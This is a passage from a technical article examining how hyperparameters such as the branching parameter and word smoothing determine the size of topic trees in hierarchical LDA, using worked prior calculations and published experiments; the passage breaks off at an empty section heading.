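# How hyperparameters set the size and depth of topic trees in Bayesian nonparametric models

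## Topic trees and the claim that the data choose their size

A topic model is a statistical model used to find the themes in a collection of documents. Each topic is a probability distribution over the words of a vocabulary. In one topic, for example, "gene" might have a probability of 4%, "dna" 2% and "tax" almost zero. Each document mixes the topics in its own proportions. Hierarchical topic models also arrange the topics in a tree, with general vocabulary at the root and more specialised vocabulary towards the leaves. Some of these models are Bayesian nonparametric, which means that the number of topics has no upper limit, and their developers say that the documents determine how many topics the tree has. But the analyst still has to choose several numbers, called hyperparameters or settings, before fitting the model. Anyone who reads the finished tree as a description of the collection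 needs to know how much of it came from the documents and how much from those settings.

### Topics and their number

The simplest topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA). Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003) defined it in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation* by an imaginary procedure for writing a document. The procedure first draws the document's topic proportions at random from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of proportions that sum to one. Then, for each word, it picks a topic according to those proportions and picks the word from that topic. Fitting the model works backwards from the words to infer which topics and proportions probably produced them.

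Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possible hidden structure given the observed words. This probability, called the posterior, is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. The prior is the probability that the model gives to a structure before anyone looks at the documents, and the likelihood is the probability of the observed words under that structure. For a topic model, nobody can compute the posterior exactly, because it involves a sum over every way of assigning words to topics. Analysts therefore approximate it, often with Gibbs sampling. A program starts from some assignment, redraws one piece at a time given all the rest, and after enough rounds visits each structure with a frequency roughly proportional to its posterior probability.

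In LDA, the analyst sets the number of topics before fitting the model. *Latent Dirichlet Allocation* describes this number as "assumed known and fixed". In *Introduction to Probabilistic Topic Models*, Blei chose 100 topics for 17,000 articles from *Science* and 20 for the *Yale Law Journal*. An analyst who is unsure of the number can fit LDA at several sizes and compare the results. This approach is impractical for trees because there are too many to compare. Just 25 nodes can form about two billion rooted trees of different shapes.

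### The Chinese restaurant process

The Bayesian nonparametric way round the problem is to put a prior on groupings of every size at once. Its building block is the Chinese restaurant process (CRP), a random way of grouping items one by one. The picture is of a restaurant with endless tables, where customers are items and tables are groups. The first customer takes the first table. After that, the nth customer sits

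- at occupied table k with probability nₖ / (γ + n − 1),
- at a new table with probability γ / (γ + n − 1),

where nₖ is the number of people already at table k. The branching parameter γ is a positive number that sets how readily customers open new tables; some papers write it α. Here is one way that five documents might sit down when γ = 1.

| Document | Probabilities on arrival | Table taken |
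|---|---|---|
| 1 | new 1 | A |
| 2 | A 1/2, new 1/2 | A |
| 3 | A 2/3, new 1/3 | B |
| 4 | A 2/4, B 1/4, new 1/4 | A |
| 5 | A 3/5, B 1/5, new 1/5 | C |

Multiplying the probabilities of the five moves gives 1 × 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 1/5 = 1/60. If documents 1 and 2 each sit alone and documents 3, 4 and 5 share a table, the product is 1 × 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/4 × 2/5, which is also 1/60. The products match because the order of arrival doesn't affect the probability of a seating. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Nonparametric Models* (Gershman and Blei, 2011) shows that this probability depends only on the number of groups and the size of each. This is convenient for Gibbs sampling, since the program can treat whichever document it is redrawing as the last to arrive.

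The restaurant has infinitely many tables, or components. The occupied tables are the clusters, so five documents can form at most five. The number of clusters depends heavily on γ. The chance that all five documents end up at a single table is 82% when γ = 0.1, 20% when γ = 1, and less than 1% when γ = 5. These probabilities don't depend on the words in the documents. In larger collections, the expected number of clusters grows roughly as γ times the logarithm of the number of documents.

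### From a restaurant to a tree of topics

Blei, Griffiths and colleagues extended the CRP from groups to trees in *Hierarchical Topic Models and the Nested Chinese Restaurant Process* (2003). They imagined a city with many such restaurants. Each table has a card naming another restaurant, and no two cards name the same one. A tourist starts at the root restaurant and picks a table by the CRP rule. The next evening he goes to the restaurant named on that table's card, picks a table by the same rule, and so on. His route is a path down a tree. In the nested CRP, each document follows one such path from the root, and a CRP at each node determines the next branch.

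On the next evening, documents 1, 2 and 4 from the example above go to restaurant A. Document 4 is the third customer there, because only visitors to A count. Suppose 1 and 2 share a table and 4 opens its own, while documents 3 and 5 are alone in restaurants B and C. The tree now has a root, three nodes below it and four leaves, which makes eight topics for five documents. Under this prior, nodes with fewer visitors are more likely to split. A sixth document would open a new branch at the root with probability 1/6, whereas the next visitor to B would open one there with probability 1/2.

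A path gives a document a list of topics, and the model then needs a rule for dividing the document's words among them. Stick-breaking supplies one. Take a stick of length 1, break off a random fraction V₁, then break a fraction V₂ off what remains, and continue for ever. The ith piece has length

θᵢ = Vᵢ × (1 − V₁) × … × (1 − Vᵢ₋₁),

and the pieces sum to one. In the version that matters here, each fraction comes from a beta distribution with parameters mπ and (1 − m)π. Its average is m, and a larger π holds it closer to that average. With m = 0.5, the first level of the path gets half of a document's words on average, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and everything deeper shares the last eighth. If π is 100, the fractions have a standard deviation of 0.05, so documents barely differ. If π is 1, it is 0.35, and some documents will take nearly all their words from the root while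 others take hardly any. (The CRP is a relative of this construction. When mπ = 1 and (1 − m)π = γ, and each customer picks a piece of the stick with probability equal to its length, the resulting groups follow a CRP with branching parameter γ.)

Hierarchical latent Dirichlet allocation (hLDA) combines these parts. *The Nested Chinese Restaurant Process and Bayesian Nonparametric Inference of Topic Hierarchies* (Blei, Griffiths and Jordan, 2007) describes the full version, in which the imaginary procedure for writing a collection goes as follows.

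1. For every node of the infinite tree, draw a topic from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter η.
2. For each document, draw a path from the nested CRP with parameter γ.
3. Draw the document's level weights by stick-breaking with m and π.
4. For each word, draw a level from those weights, then draw the word from the topic at that level of the path.

Every path passes through the root, so the posterior favours a root topic made of words that all the documents use, such as "the" and "of", even though none of these steps defines what "general" means. A node one level down serves only the documents whose paths pass through it and tends to collect the words they share. The drawback is that a document can use only the topics on its own path, whereas in LDA it can use any topic.

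An analyst has four things to set:

- **Branching parameter γ:** how readily a document opens a new branch.
- **Smoothing parameter η:** how many words each topic favours; small values give topics with few probable words and, as a consequence, tend to give larger trees.
- **Level weights (m, π):** the mean share of words taken at each level, and how closely documents keep to it.
- **Number of levels:** either unlimited or cut off at a depth fixed before fitting, which is a form of truncation.

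The paper's discussion of typical values swaps the two symbols, giving π = 0.5 and m = 100, although m by definition lies between 0 and 1.

To fit hLDA, the Gibbs sampler alternates between two jobs. It redraws the level of each word, and it redraws the path of each document. The candidates for a path are all the existing routes to a leaf, plus one new route branching off at each internal node. The sampler picks among them with probability proportional to

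(prior probability of the path, given the other documents' paths and γ) × (probability of the document's words on that path, given η).

The analyst usually reports the single most probable tree that the sampler visited.

### What its authors claim for the model

Blei and colleagues' stated aim for hLDA is to "let the data speak". Models with a fixed tree, they write, "force us to commit to one in advance of seeing the data". The nested CRP prior instead allows trees of any depth and any branching, and the posterior favours the ones that best explain the documents. They also stress that the learned tree can grow, since a new document about a new subject can start its own branch.

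Others have put it more strongly. Blei, writing for a general audience, says that the number of topics in a Bayesian nonparametric topic model "is determined by the collection during posterior inference". Gershman and Blei describe these methods as "allowing the data to determine the complexity of the model". Similar descriptions still appear in recent papers. *Modeling Document and Section Hierarchies in Embedding Space* (2026) says the nested CRP gives each document "a path down an unbounded topic tree", and *Trustworthy Domain-Specific AI for Structured Knowledge Retrieval and Reasoning* (2026) describes it as "aiding in inferring the appropriate depth of the topic tree". That last description seems wrong, because every path in the nested CRP is infinitely long. The depth in use has to come from the level weights or from a truncation.

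The best evidence for the claim is a simulation. Blei and colleagues generated ten collections from hLDA itself, each with 100 documents of 250 words over a vocabulary of 100 words, with γ = 1, η = 0.005 and three levels. They then ran the sampler on each collection and compared the most probable tree it found with the true one. Eight of the ten matched exactly, and one had a single wrong path. In thePHremaining case, the sampler found a tree with higher posterior probability than the true one, which can happen when data are limited.

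This is a real success, since the sampler had to find the right tree among a vast number of wrong ones. But the test was about as favourable as one could design. The authors fitted the same model that had generated the documents, and they knew its settings. The topics were also easy to tell apart. With η = 0.005 and a vocabulary of 100 words, two words drawn from the same topic match about two times in three, compared with one time in a hundred for words drawn from different topics. The authors warn that similar topics, or words with several meanings, would make the tree harder to recover.

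Their earlier experiments, from 2003, partly support this. Blei and colleagues generated 50 collections from each of five three-level trees, again with 100 documents and a 100-word vocabulary, but with 1,000-word documents and less sharply separated topics. The sampler recovered the exact tree in 70% of cases for the smallest tree, which had 18 leaves, and in 30% for the largest, which had 27. It was never off by more than three nodes. Here too the settings were known, and they remark that results are "somewhat sensitive" to η.

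Real documents have no true tree to compare with the fitted one. Blei and colleagues fitted three-level trees to abstracts from three journals and found 25 topics in 536 abstracts from the *Journal of the ACM*, 52 in 1,272 from *Psychological Review*, and 56 in 12,913 from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They cite the differences between these trees, which they say came from the same settings, as a strength of the model. The comparison is fair for the first two journals, although the prior alone would give a larger collection a somewhat larger tree. The third tree does not belong in the comparison because, as they note in its caption, they fixed γ at a smaller value to get a hierarchy of reasonable size from so many abstracts.

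Elsewhere in the paper, they acknowledge that the model, despite its flexibility, makes assumptions about the tree, whose "size, shape, and character will be affected by the settings of the hyperparameters". They name η and the level weights as the most influential hyperparameters. For exploring a collection, they suggest trying various settings until a tree "meets our exploratory needs". For prediction, they would place priors on the settings and infer them too.

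### Unbounded, responsive or determined

That advice is hard to reconcile with the claim that the collection determines the number of topics, partly because the claim combines three properties that a model can have separately.

The number of topics can be *unbounded*, meaning that the prior rules out no finite number. In hLDA, branching is unbounded by construction. Depth is also unbounded in the full model, but the trees fitted to journal abstracts were limited to three levels to make them easier to display.

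The number of topics can respond to the data, so under the same settings, different documents can produce a different tree. The simulations support this well. In another of the 2003 experiments, Blei and colleagues used a flat version of the model on 210 artificial collections with between 5 and 25 true topics. They kept γ at 1 throughout, and the CRP prior recovered the number of topics better than a standard method that fits each candidate number separately and compares the fits. Since γ was the same for every collection, it could not have produced this result by itself.

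It is a stronger claim to say that the data *determine the number*. This requires two analysts with the same documents and different but equally sensible settings to get the same count, or close to it. A model can respond to the data without meeting this requirement. Suppose a tree has just a root and one level of branches, and the best existing branch for a document already holds 33 others. Under the CRP rule, the prior odds are 33 to γ in favour of joining that branch over opening a new one. If the document's words favour a new topic by 100 to 1, the combined odds favour the new branch by about 3 to 1 when γ = 1, but favour the existing branch by about the same margin when γ = 0.1. The two analysts can therefore get different numbers of branches from the same documents.

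The example has limits. A long document on an unfamiliar subject may be millions of times more probable under a new topic, and then a tenfold change in γ hardly matters. That may be why Blei and colleagues put η and the level weights ahead of γ in their warning, since γ enters once for each choice of branch while the others affect every word. In the same paper, they fitted hLDA to the *Journal of the ACM* abstracts again to compare it with LDA, this time removing the three-level limit and inferring the settings along with the tree. The most probable tree had about 140 topics, compared with 25 in the earlier fit. Because they changed the depth and the settings together, the increase cannot be attributed to either one alone. But the abstracts came from the same collection both times, so the collection alone did not determine the number of topics.

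Researchers who study the inside of neural networks must also choose a size. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites another model's activations, the vectors of numbers that model computes between input and output, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the notation of *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), it turns an activation h into coefficients z = σ(Uh + b), called latents, most of which are zero, and rebuilds the activation as Dz + c, where the columns of D are the directions. The width of the SAE is the number of latents, and L0 is the average number active on one input. Researchers hope the directions match features that the model really represents, but Shi and colleagues point out that the width is a hyperparameter, distinct from the unknown number of features. Researchers normally fix it by hand, as LDA's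 users fix the number of topics. In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) trained a separate SAE for each of five widths from about 4,000 to 64,000, and observe that researchers generally treat the choice as unimportant or tune it for each application.

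## Working out how many topics the branching parameter expects

An analyst can calculate the expected number of topics under hLDA's prior without using the documents' text, because the nested CRP assigns paths independently of the words. For a tree of fixed depth, the calculation needs only γ, the number of documents and the number of levels. The result is a baseline for the fitted tree. A fitted tree of 25 topics is more surprising if the prior alone would give about 5 than if it would give about 30.

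### One level of branches

Take the root restaurant first. Under the CRP rule, the ith document opens a new table with probability γ/(γ + i − 1), however the earlier documents sat. The expected number of occupied tables among n documents is the sum of these probabilities:

E[Kₙ] = γ/γ + γ/(γ + 1) + γ/(γ + 2) + … + γ/(γ + n − 1).

For the five documents in the earlier example, with γ = 1, this gives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 = 2.28 tables, and the documents happened to take three. Lee (2026), in *Design-Conditional Prior Elicitation for Dirichlet Process Mixtures*, a paper on choosing such priors for educational trials, points out that whether one unit opens a new cluster is independent of whether the earlier ones did. The variance of Kₙ is therefore also a sum, with terms γ(i − 1)/(γ + i − 1)².

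For 536 documents, the size of the *Journal of the ACM* collection, the expected number of branches at the root is about 1.7 when γ = 0.1, 6.9 when γ = 1 and 40 when γ = 10. At γ = 1 the standard deviation is 2.3, so a tree drawn from the prior usually has five to nine branches at the root.

Once i is much larger than γ, each term in the sum is close to γ/i, and the sum of 1/i grows like the natural logarithm, which gives the rule that the count grows as γ log n. The rule describes this growth well but is a poor estimate of the count itself. For 536 documents it gives 0.6, 6.3 and 63 at the three values of γ. The last figure is over 50% higher than the true 40, because the early terms are much smaller than γ/i (the first is 1, but the rule treats it as 10). A computer can calculate the full sum instantly, so there is little reason to use the rule on a real collection.

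Because growth is logarithmic, the size of the collection affects the expected number of branches much less than γ does. Doubling the number of documents adds only about 0.7γ branches. At γ = 1, increasing the collection from 536 documents to 12,913 raises the expected number from 6.9 to 10.0, whereas increasing γ to 10 with the original 536 documents raises it to 40. Giordano, Liu and colleagues (2021) note in *Evaluating Sensitivity to the Stick-Breaking Prior in Bayesian Nonparametrics* that, in the limit, the number of clusters drawn from the prior is directly proportional to this parameter, and warn that the number inferred from a given dataset may therefore depend strongly on it.

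Someone who expects about ten main subjects among 536 documents can also solve the sum for γ, which gives roughly 1.6. That value holds only for a collection of that size. Lee recommends starting from an expected number of groups because people find it easier to estimate than the value of an abstract parameter. For priors with a less convenient formula, Greve, Grün and colleagues (2020), in *Spying on the prior of the number of data clusters*, developed a method for computing the distribution of the number of clusters and released it as the R package fipp.

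A value of γ that gives a plausible number of branches can still give implausible branch sizes. Under the CRP, the probability that a randomly chosen document belongs to a branch with more than a fraction t of the total mass is (1 − t)^γ, a formula Lee uses as a check. With γ = 1 and t = 0.5, this probability is one half. So when γ = 1 gives an expected seven branches, usually one or two are very large and several are tiny. An analyst who expects seven subfields of similar size can't express that prior with any value of γ, because raising γ evens out the sizes but also adds branches.

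### Adding a third level

A three-level tree has a root, the branches just counted, and a third level where each branch splits again by its own CRP. The number of third-level nodes depends on how many second-level branches there are of each size, because a branch with more documents will split into more parts.

Wang (2026) notes in *On central limit theorems for the Ewens–Pitman model* that when γ = 1, the CRP corresponds to a uniformly random permutation, with the groups as its cycles. A permutation sends each item to a position, and following an item from position to position eventually leads back to where it started, which completes a cycle. In a random permutation of n items, the cycle containing any particular item is equally likely to have any length from 1 to n. Each document therefore has a 1/n chance of being in a group of size j, so on average one document is in such a group. Since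 each of these groups has j members, the expected number of them is 1/j. On average, the tree has one branch with a single document, half a branch with two documents, a third of a branch with three, and so on.

A branch with j documents splits into h(j) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/j nodes on average, by the formula from the previous section of the calculation. The expected number of third-level nodes is therefore

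h(1)/1 + h(2)/2 + … + h(n)/n.

Written out, this is the sum of 1/(i × j) over all pairs with i no larger than j. Now let H be the sum of 1/i up to n, and H₂ the sum of 1/i². Multiplying out H² gives every pair with i and j different twice, and every pair with i = j once. Adding H₂ supplies the missing second copy of the equal pairs, and halving the total leaves each pair once:

expected third-level nodes = (H² + H₂)/2.

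For five documents, this comes to 3.3 third-level nodes, so the whole tree averages 1 + 2.3 + 3.3 = 6.6 nodes. The example tree had eight, slightly more than the average. For 536 documents, H is 6.86 and H₂ is 1.64, which gives 24.4 third-level nodes and a tree of 1 + 6.9 + 24.4 ≈ 32 topics.

For other values of γ, the expected number of branches of size j is γ/j times the product of (n − i)/(γ + n − 1 − i) for i from 0 to j − 1. Every factor in the product equals 1 when γ = 1. Multiplying the expected number of branches of each size by the expected number of parts that a branch of that size splits into, then summing over all sizes, gives the following totals for 536 documents.

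| γ | Second-level nodes | Third-level nodes | Whole tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 2.5 | about 5 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 24.4 | about 32 |
| 10 | 40 | about 255 | about 300 |

The nesting makes the tree more sensitive to γ than a flat grouping is. Gnedin and Iksanov (2018) proved in *On nested infinite occupancy scheme in random environment* that, as a collection of n documents grows, the number of nodes j levels below the root grows as (γ log n)^j / j!. Two levels below the root, a tenfold rise in γ therefore eventually produces a hundredfold rise in nodes. In a collection of 536 documents, raising γ from 1 to 10 produces only about ten times as many nodes at that level, partly because no level can have more nodes than there are documents. Like γ log n, the formula describes growth and is too low as an estimate here, giving 19.7 nodes at that level for γ = 1, compared with the exact 24.4.

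The spread matters as much as the average in comparing a fitted tree with the prior. For 536 documents and γ = 1, the standard deviation of the whole tree's size is about 10 nodes. It is this large because the levels vary together, since a tree with more second-level branches than average has more places where third-level nodes can form. *On intermediate levels of nested occupancy scheme in random environment* (Buraczewski, Dovgay and Iksanov, 2020) gives the limiting covariances between levels at γ = 1, which imply a correlation of 0.87 between the second and third levels. Further levels would add more nodes in the same way, so any figure for the size of a tree must be given with its depth.

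### Growth faster than a logarithm

Logarithmic growth is itself an assumption, and no choice of γ removes it. The Pitman–Yor process is a version of the CRP with a second parameter, here called the discount d, between 0 and 1. If K tables are occupied when the nth customer arrives, the customer

- joins table k with probability (nₖ − d) / (γ + n − 1),
- opens a new table with probability (γ + dK) / (γ + n − 1).

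The discount parameter d reduces the weight of each occupied table by d and adds the total to the weight of a new table. For a given number of customers, a new table is therefore more likely when more tables are occupied. Setting d = 0 gives the ordinary Chinese restaurant process (CRP).

With a positive discount, the number of groups grows as n^d. At γ = 1 and d = 0.5, the expected number is about 50 among 536 documents and about 254 among 12,913. The ordinary CRP with the same γ gives 6.9 and 10.0. The count also becomes less predictable. Wang explains that the number of groups divided by n^d converges to a random limit, so two very large collections generated with identical settings can have group counts that differ by a constant factor. *Concentration in the Generalized Chinese Restaurant Process* (2018) also lists the case of a negative discount, where γ equals −d times a whole number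 m and the number of groups stops at m.

The analyst chooses between these rules before fitting, by selecting a type of prior. This choice determines whether new subjects should become rare quickly or slowly as the collection grows, and the analyst cannot see its effect by varying γ afterwards.

### The published trees beside their prior

The text by Blei and colleagues gives γ = 1 for all three journal trees described earlier, so the same calculation applies to each.

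| Journal | Abstracts | Expected topics at γ = 1 | Standard deviation | Topics in the fitted tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Journal of the ACM* | 536 | 32 | 10 | 25 |
| *Psychological Review* | 1,272 | 39 | 12 | 52 |
| *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* | 12,913 | 62 | 18 | 56 |

All three fitted trees are close to the size expected before any word is read. The first is 0.7 standard deviations below the average and the second 1.1 above it. (The later 140-topic fit does not belong in the table, because it had no limit on levels.)

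The table's agreement for the third journal is a coincidence, because that tree was actually fitted with the smaller γ mentioned in the paper's caption. The paper doesn't give that value, so the correct expected size can't be calculated. If γ were 0.5, for instance, the prior alone would give about 27 topics, half as many as the fitted tree has.

The caption is also some evidence that both the documents and γ affected the size of the fitted tree. If the size had simply followed the prior, γ = 1 would have produced about 62 topics, hardly more than the 56 in the published tree, and there would have been little reason to lower γ. Presumably the tree at γ = 1 was, or looked likely to be, much larger. That would mean that the abstracts raised the number of topics above what the prior alone would give, and that lowering γ could reduce it.

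For the other two journals, the evidence is too weak to conclude that the prior determined the size of the tree. With a standard deviation of 10, anything from 22 to 42 topics would look close to the prior for the *Journal of the ACM*, and a count determined entirely by the words could easily fall in that range. The authors might also have chosen γ = 1 because it gave readable trees. In that case, they informally fitted the setting to the documents, and some agreement between the prior and the topic count is to be expected.

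The difference between the two journals is at best weak evidence that the documents, and not only the prior, influenced the number of topics. The number of topics rose from 25 to 52, while the number expected under the prior rose by only 7. But two trees drawn at random from the prior for these two collections would differ by at least 27 topics perhaps one time in ten.

An inferred count far from the prior expectation also does not show that the data determined it. Lee ran simulations with a related model that clusters sites, such as schools, by the effect of a programme at each one. The model inferred the clusters together with the concentration parameter, which plays the role of γ and had its own prior, called a hyperprior. Under a common default hyperprior, the expected number of clusters among 100 sites was 4.8. Lee generated effects from 5, 10 or 30 components and added enough noise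 to blur the differences between them. The average inferred count was well below the prior expectation, but it was about 1.5 in all three cases and so carried no information about the true number.

A better comparison holds the documents fixed and changes γ. For the *Journal of the ACM* abstracts, one would refit the three-level tree at γ = 0.1, 1 and 10, where the prior alone gives about 5, 32 and 300 topics. The more the fitted tree grew with the prior instead of staying near 25 topics, the more γ rather than the words would be determining its size. The result would probably fall somewhere between these two extremes.

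Lee made this comparison on noisy data generated from ten components. Raising the expected count behind the hyperprior from 5 to 20 raised the average inferred count from 1.51 to 15.03. The inferred counts still differed between hyperpriors as the number of sites increased from 25 to 200.

A topic tree should change less than this, because each of Lee's sites contributes one imprecise number, whereas a *Journal of the ACM* abstract contributes about 127 words, all of which help determine which path fits best. Blei and colleagues' published results don't show how much less, since they include only one three-level tree for each journal.

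## Setting the smoothing of words within topics

The smoothing parameter η often has more influence than the branching parameter γ on the size of the fitted tree, because γ contributes once for each choice of branch and η contributes through every word. Even a new path several levels long brings in only one factor of γ, at the node where it leaves the existing tree. (Every restaurant below that node is empty, and the first customer in an empty restaurant takes a new table with certainty.)

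In *Scalable Inference for Nested Chinese Restaurant Process Topic Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2017) fitted hLDA to collections of up to 131 million web pages and found that a document's words can far outweigh the prior in the choice of path. The log-probability of the words on a path is a sum over every word, and it can differ by hundreds between paths, which makes the sampler's choice "almost deterministic". In one experiment, on 3,000 *New York Times* articles, they set γ to 10⁻⁴⁰. Under the prior alone, that would send almost every document down the same path. In the sampler, however, lowering γ from 1 to 10⁻⁴⁰ reduces the log-odds of a new branch by only about 92, and the words can produce differences of hundreds.

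γ can control the size of the tree, but the change in γ may have to be very large. Chen and colleagues tuned γ to keep the number of topics around 300 in one experiment and around 500 in another, although their abstract describes the hierarchy as "automatically determined by the data".

### The probability of a topic's words

Suppose a topic has already produced N words, and nᵥ of them were the word v. If the vocabulary has V words, the probability that the topic's next word is v is

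(nᵥ + η) / (N + Vη).

The topic behaves as if it had started with η imaginary uses of each of the V words in the vocabulary, or Vη imaginary words in total. A few real words are enough to reshape the topic when η is small, but a large η keeps it close to uniform until it has produced many real words.

Multiplying these probabilities over all the words that a topic has produced gives the marginal likelihood of its word counts:

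p(words | η) = Γ(Vη) / Γ(Vη + N) × the product over all v of Γ(nᵥ + η) / Γ(η).

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole, with Γ(n) = (n − 1)! when n is whole. The formula is "marginal" because it averages over every word distribution the topic might have, weighted by the Dirichlet prior, so the sampler does not need the distribution itself. Blei and colleagues score a path for a document by computing this quantity at each level with and without the document's words, dividing the first value by the second, and multiplying the ratios across levels.

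### One topic or two

A small example shows how η can determine whether two documents share one topic or have separate ones. The vocabulary has 100 words, and each document is ten words long. Document A uses the word c five times and the word a five times. Document B uses c five times and b five times. Half of each document overlaps with the other, so either grouping would be reasonable. To keep the arithmetic simple, each document uses a single topic, with no root above it.

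With A already in a topic, B can either join it or start a new one. At η = 0.01, the prior adds one imaginary word to each topic. B's first c has probability 5.01/11, or 46%, in A's topic, but only 0.01/1, or 1%, in an empty topic, which favours sharing by 46 to 1. But the new topic adapts quickly. B's second c has a probability of about 50% in either topic, and the third, fourth and fifth are more probable in the new one. The word b is new to both topics, but each use of it favours the new topic by between 2 and 2.7 to 1, because that topic contains fewer other words.

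At η = 1, the prior adds 100 imaginary words to each topic, so a new topic adapts slowly. Five uses of c raise its probability in the new topic from 1% to only 5.7%, barely more than the 5.5% that B's first c would have in A's topic. The advantage for b almost disappears too, because ten real words make little difference among 100 imaginary ones.

| η | Five uses of c | Five uses of b | Whole document |
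|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21 to 1 for one topic | 62 to 1 for two | 3 to 1 for two topics |
| 1 | 158 to 1 for one topic | 1.6 to 1 for two | 101 to 1 for one topic |

The odds are even at about η = 0.02. Nothing about the documents has changed between the rows of the table.

For two documents, the prior odds of a split are γ to 1, so γ multiplies the odds in the last column. Two topics are more probable than one if γ is above 100 at η = 1, or above about a third at η = 0.01. Raising η from 0.01 to 1 therefore has the same effect on these two documents as dividing γ by 300.

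If both documents are twice as long, so that each has ten uses of c and ten of its other word, the odds become about 1,500 to 1 for two topics at η = 0.01 and about 6,400 to 1 for one topic at η = 1. The contribution of γ stays the same, but changing η from 0.01 to 1 now shifts the odds as much as changing γ by a factor of nearly ten million.

Longer documents increase the influence of η only up to a point. If A and B keep the same proportions but have 100 words each, the odds at η = 1 are about 1.6 million to 1 in favour of one topic. At 200 words each, they are about 24,000 to 1 in favour of two, because the real words now outweigh the imaginary ones even under heavy smoothing. The influence of η is therefore greatest when topics have roughly as many real words as the prior adds, or fewer.

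A smaller η does not always favour more topics, either. Suppose that A and B, back at their original length, also share a second word, d, which each uses five times. The likelihood then favours one topic by 25 to 1 at η = 0.01 and by 44 to 1 at η = 0.001. Each distinct word that the documents share starts again from a tiny probability in a new topic, which lowers the likelihood of splitting more when η is smaller. This matters less in hLDA than in a model with no hierarchy and one topic per document, because words that all documents use can move up to the root. The topics lower down then mostly have to explain words that differ between documents, and for those words a small η favours splitting. This fits the larger trees that Blei and colleagues expect at small η.

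The amount of smoothing that a given η adds also depends on the size of the vocabulary. For the three journal trees described earlier, Blei and colleagues set η to 2.0 at the root, 1.0 at the second level and 0.5 at the third, to encourage broad topics at the top and narrow ones at the bottom. The *Journal of the ACM* vocabulary had 1,539 words, so each third-level topic started with about 770 imaginary words. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* vocabulary had 7,200 words, so each third-level topic started with 3,600. Keeping η constant across collections therefore does not keep the amount of smoothing constant, which is another reason to compare the fitted trees cautiously.

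### From two thousand topics to two

Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and tuning of hierarchical topic models based on Renyi entropy approach*, measured the effect of η on real collections. They fitted hLDA to four sets of documents that people had already sorted into classes:

- Lenta, 8,630 Russian news items in 10 classes;
- 20 Newsgroups, 15,425 English items in 20 classes;
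- a balanced subset of Web of Science, 11,967 abstracts of scientific papers in 7 fields, divided into 33 areas;
- a balanced subset of Amazon product reviews, 32,774 reviews in 6 categories, divided into 27 subcategories.

"Balanced" here means the set leaves out classes with few documents. Koltcov and colleagues fixed the depth at three levels, as in the original work on hLDA, and tried seven values of η: 0.001, 0.01, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1. They ran the program ten times at each value and reported the smallest and largest number of topics at the second and third levels. The results for the three English collections at four of those values were as follows.

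| Collection and level | Labelled classes | η = 0.001 | η = 0.2 | η = 0.5 | η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups, second | 20, on one level | 288–358 | 6–11 | 3–5 | 2–4 |
| 20 Newsgroups, third | | 911–1,402 | 14–18 | 5–9 | 3–6 |
| Web of Science, second | 7 | 482–652 | 2–5 | 2 | 2 |
| Web of Science, third | 33 | 1,751–2,242 | 6–13 | 2–3 | 2–3 |
| Amazon, second | 6 | 108–148 | 3 | 2–3 | 2 |
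| Amazon, third | 27 | 561–654 | 5–6 | 3–4 | 2–3 |

On Web of Science, the number of third-level topics fell from about two thousand to two or three, with the same abstracts and program throughout. At γ = 1, the prior alone would give a collection the size of 20 Newsgroups about 10 second-level topics and 53 third-level ones. The fitted trees had roughly thirty times that many second-level topics at one end of the range of η, and less than half that many at the other.

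Vocabulary size helps explain why the fall was so steep. 20 Newsgroups has 50,965 distinct words, so a new topic starts with about 51 imaginary words at η = 0.001 and with 50,965 at η = 1. At η = 1, a topic made from a handful of documents is still almost uniform over the vocabulary, and it gives those documents a much lower probability than a large existing topic would. Vocabulary size also explains why Blei and colleagues could get 25 topics from just 536 abstracts with values of η between 0.5 and 2. Their vocabulary was much smaller, so a third-level topic started with 770 imaginary words, which corresponds to an η of only about 0.015 in 20 Newsgroups.

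The Russian collection, Lenta, was least sensitive to η. It had between 6 and 11 second-level topics at both η = 0.001 and η = 0.01, a range that includes the 10 labelled classes. This stability is the best sign in the experiment that a topic count comes from the documents rather than from η. But the third level shrank from 31–67 topics to 13–30 between the same two settings, and at η = 0.2 the second level had only 2 or 3 topics.

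### Where the labelled counts fall

For the two collections with two levels of labels, the numbers of labels fall between the numbers of topics that Koltcov and colleagues found at two consecutive values of η, 0.01 and 0.2. At η = 0.01, Web of Science had 68–93 topics at the second level and 325–453 at the third, about ten times its 7 fields and 33 areas. At η = 0.2, it had only 2–5 and 6–13. Amazon, which has 6 categories and 27 subcategories, had 23–36 and 108–122 topics at η = 0.01, and 3 and 5–6 at η = 0.2.

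A setting in this gap might well have produced topic counts close to the labelled numbers. If the counts fall smoothly on logarithmic scales, the second and third levels of the Web of Science tree would both reach the labelled numbers at an η between about 0.07 and 0.1. For Amazon, the corresponding values are about 0.04 and 0.08. These figures are rough interpolations between two points, but they suggest that hLDA could produce a tree of about the right size for either collection if the analyst already knew that size and adjusted η to match.

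An analyst without labels would need another way to find that value. Koltcov and colleagues tried log-likelihood and Renyi entropy (a measure based on how strongly the topics concentrate on particular words), but could not identify a suitable η for hLDA with either. They also found that the counts differed considerably between runs with identical settings. They judged the results too unstable below η = 0.3 and the counts wrong above it. They conclude that the model's "extreme instability" rules it out for practical work, but leave open that later versions might be more stable.

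The stated reason for this verdict seems to be a weaker objection to the model than its sensitivity to η. At η = 0.001, the largest second-level count for 20 Newsgroups was 24% above the smallest, whereas raising η from 0.001 to 1 reduced the count about a hundredfold. An analyst could accept an answer of roughly 300 topics more easily than one that is 300 or 3 depending on a value they had little basis for choosing.

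### What the experiment held fixed

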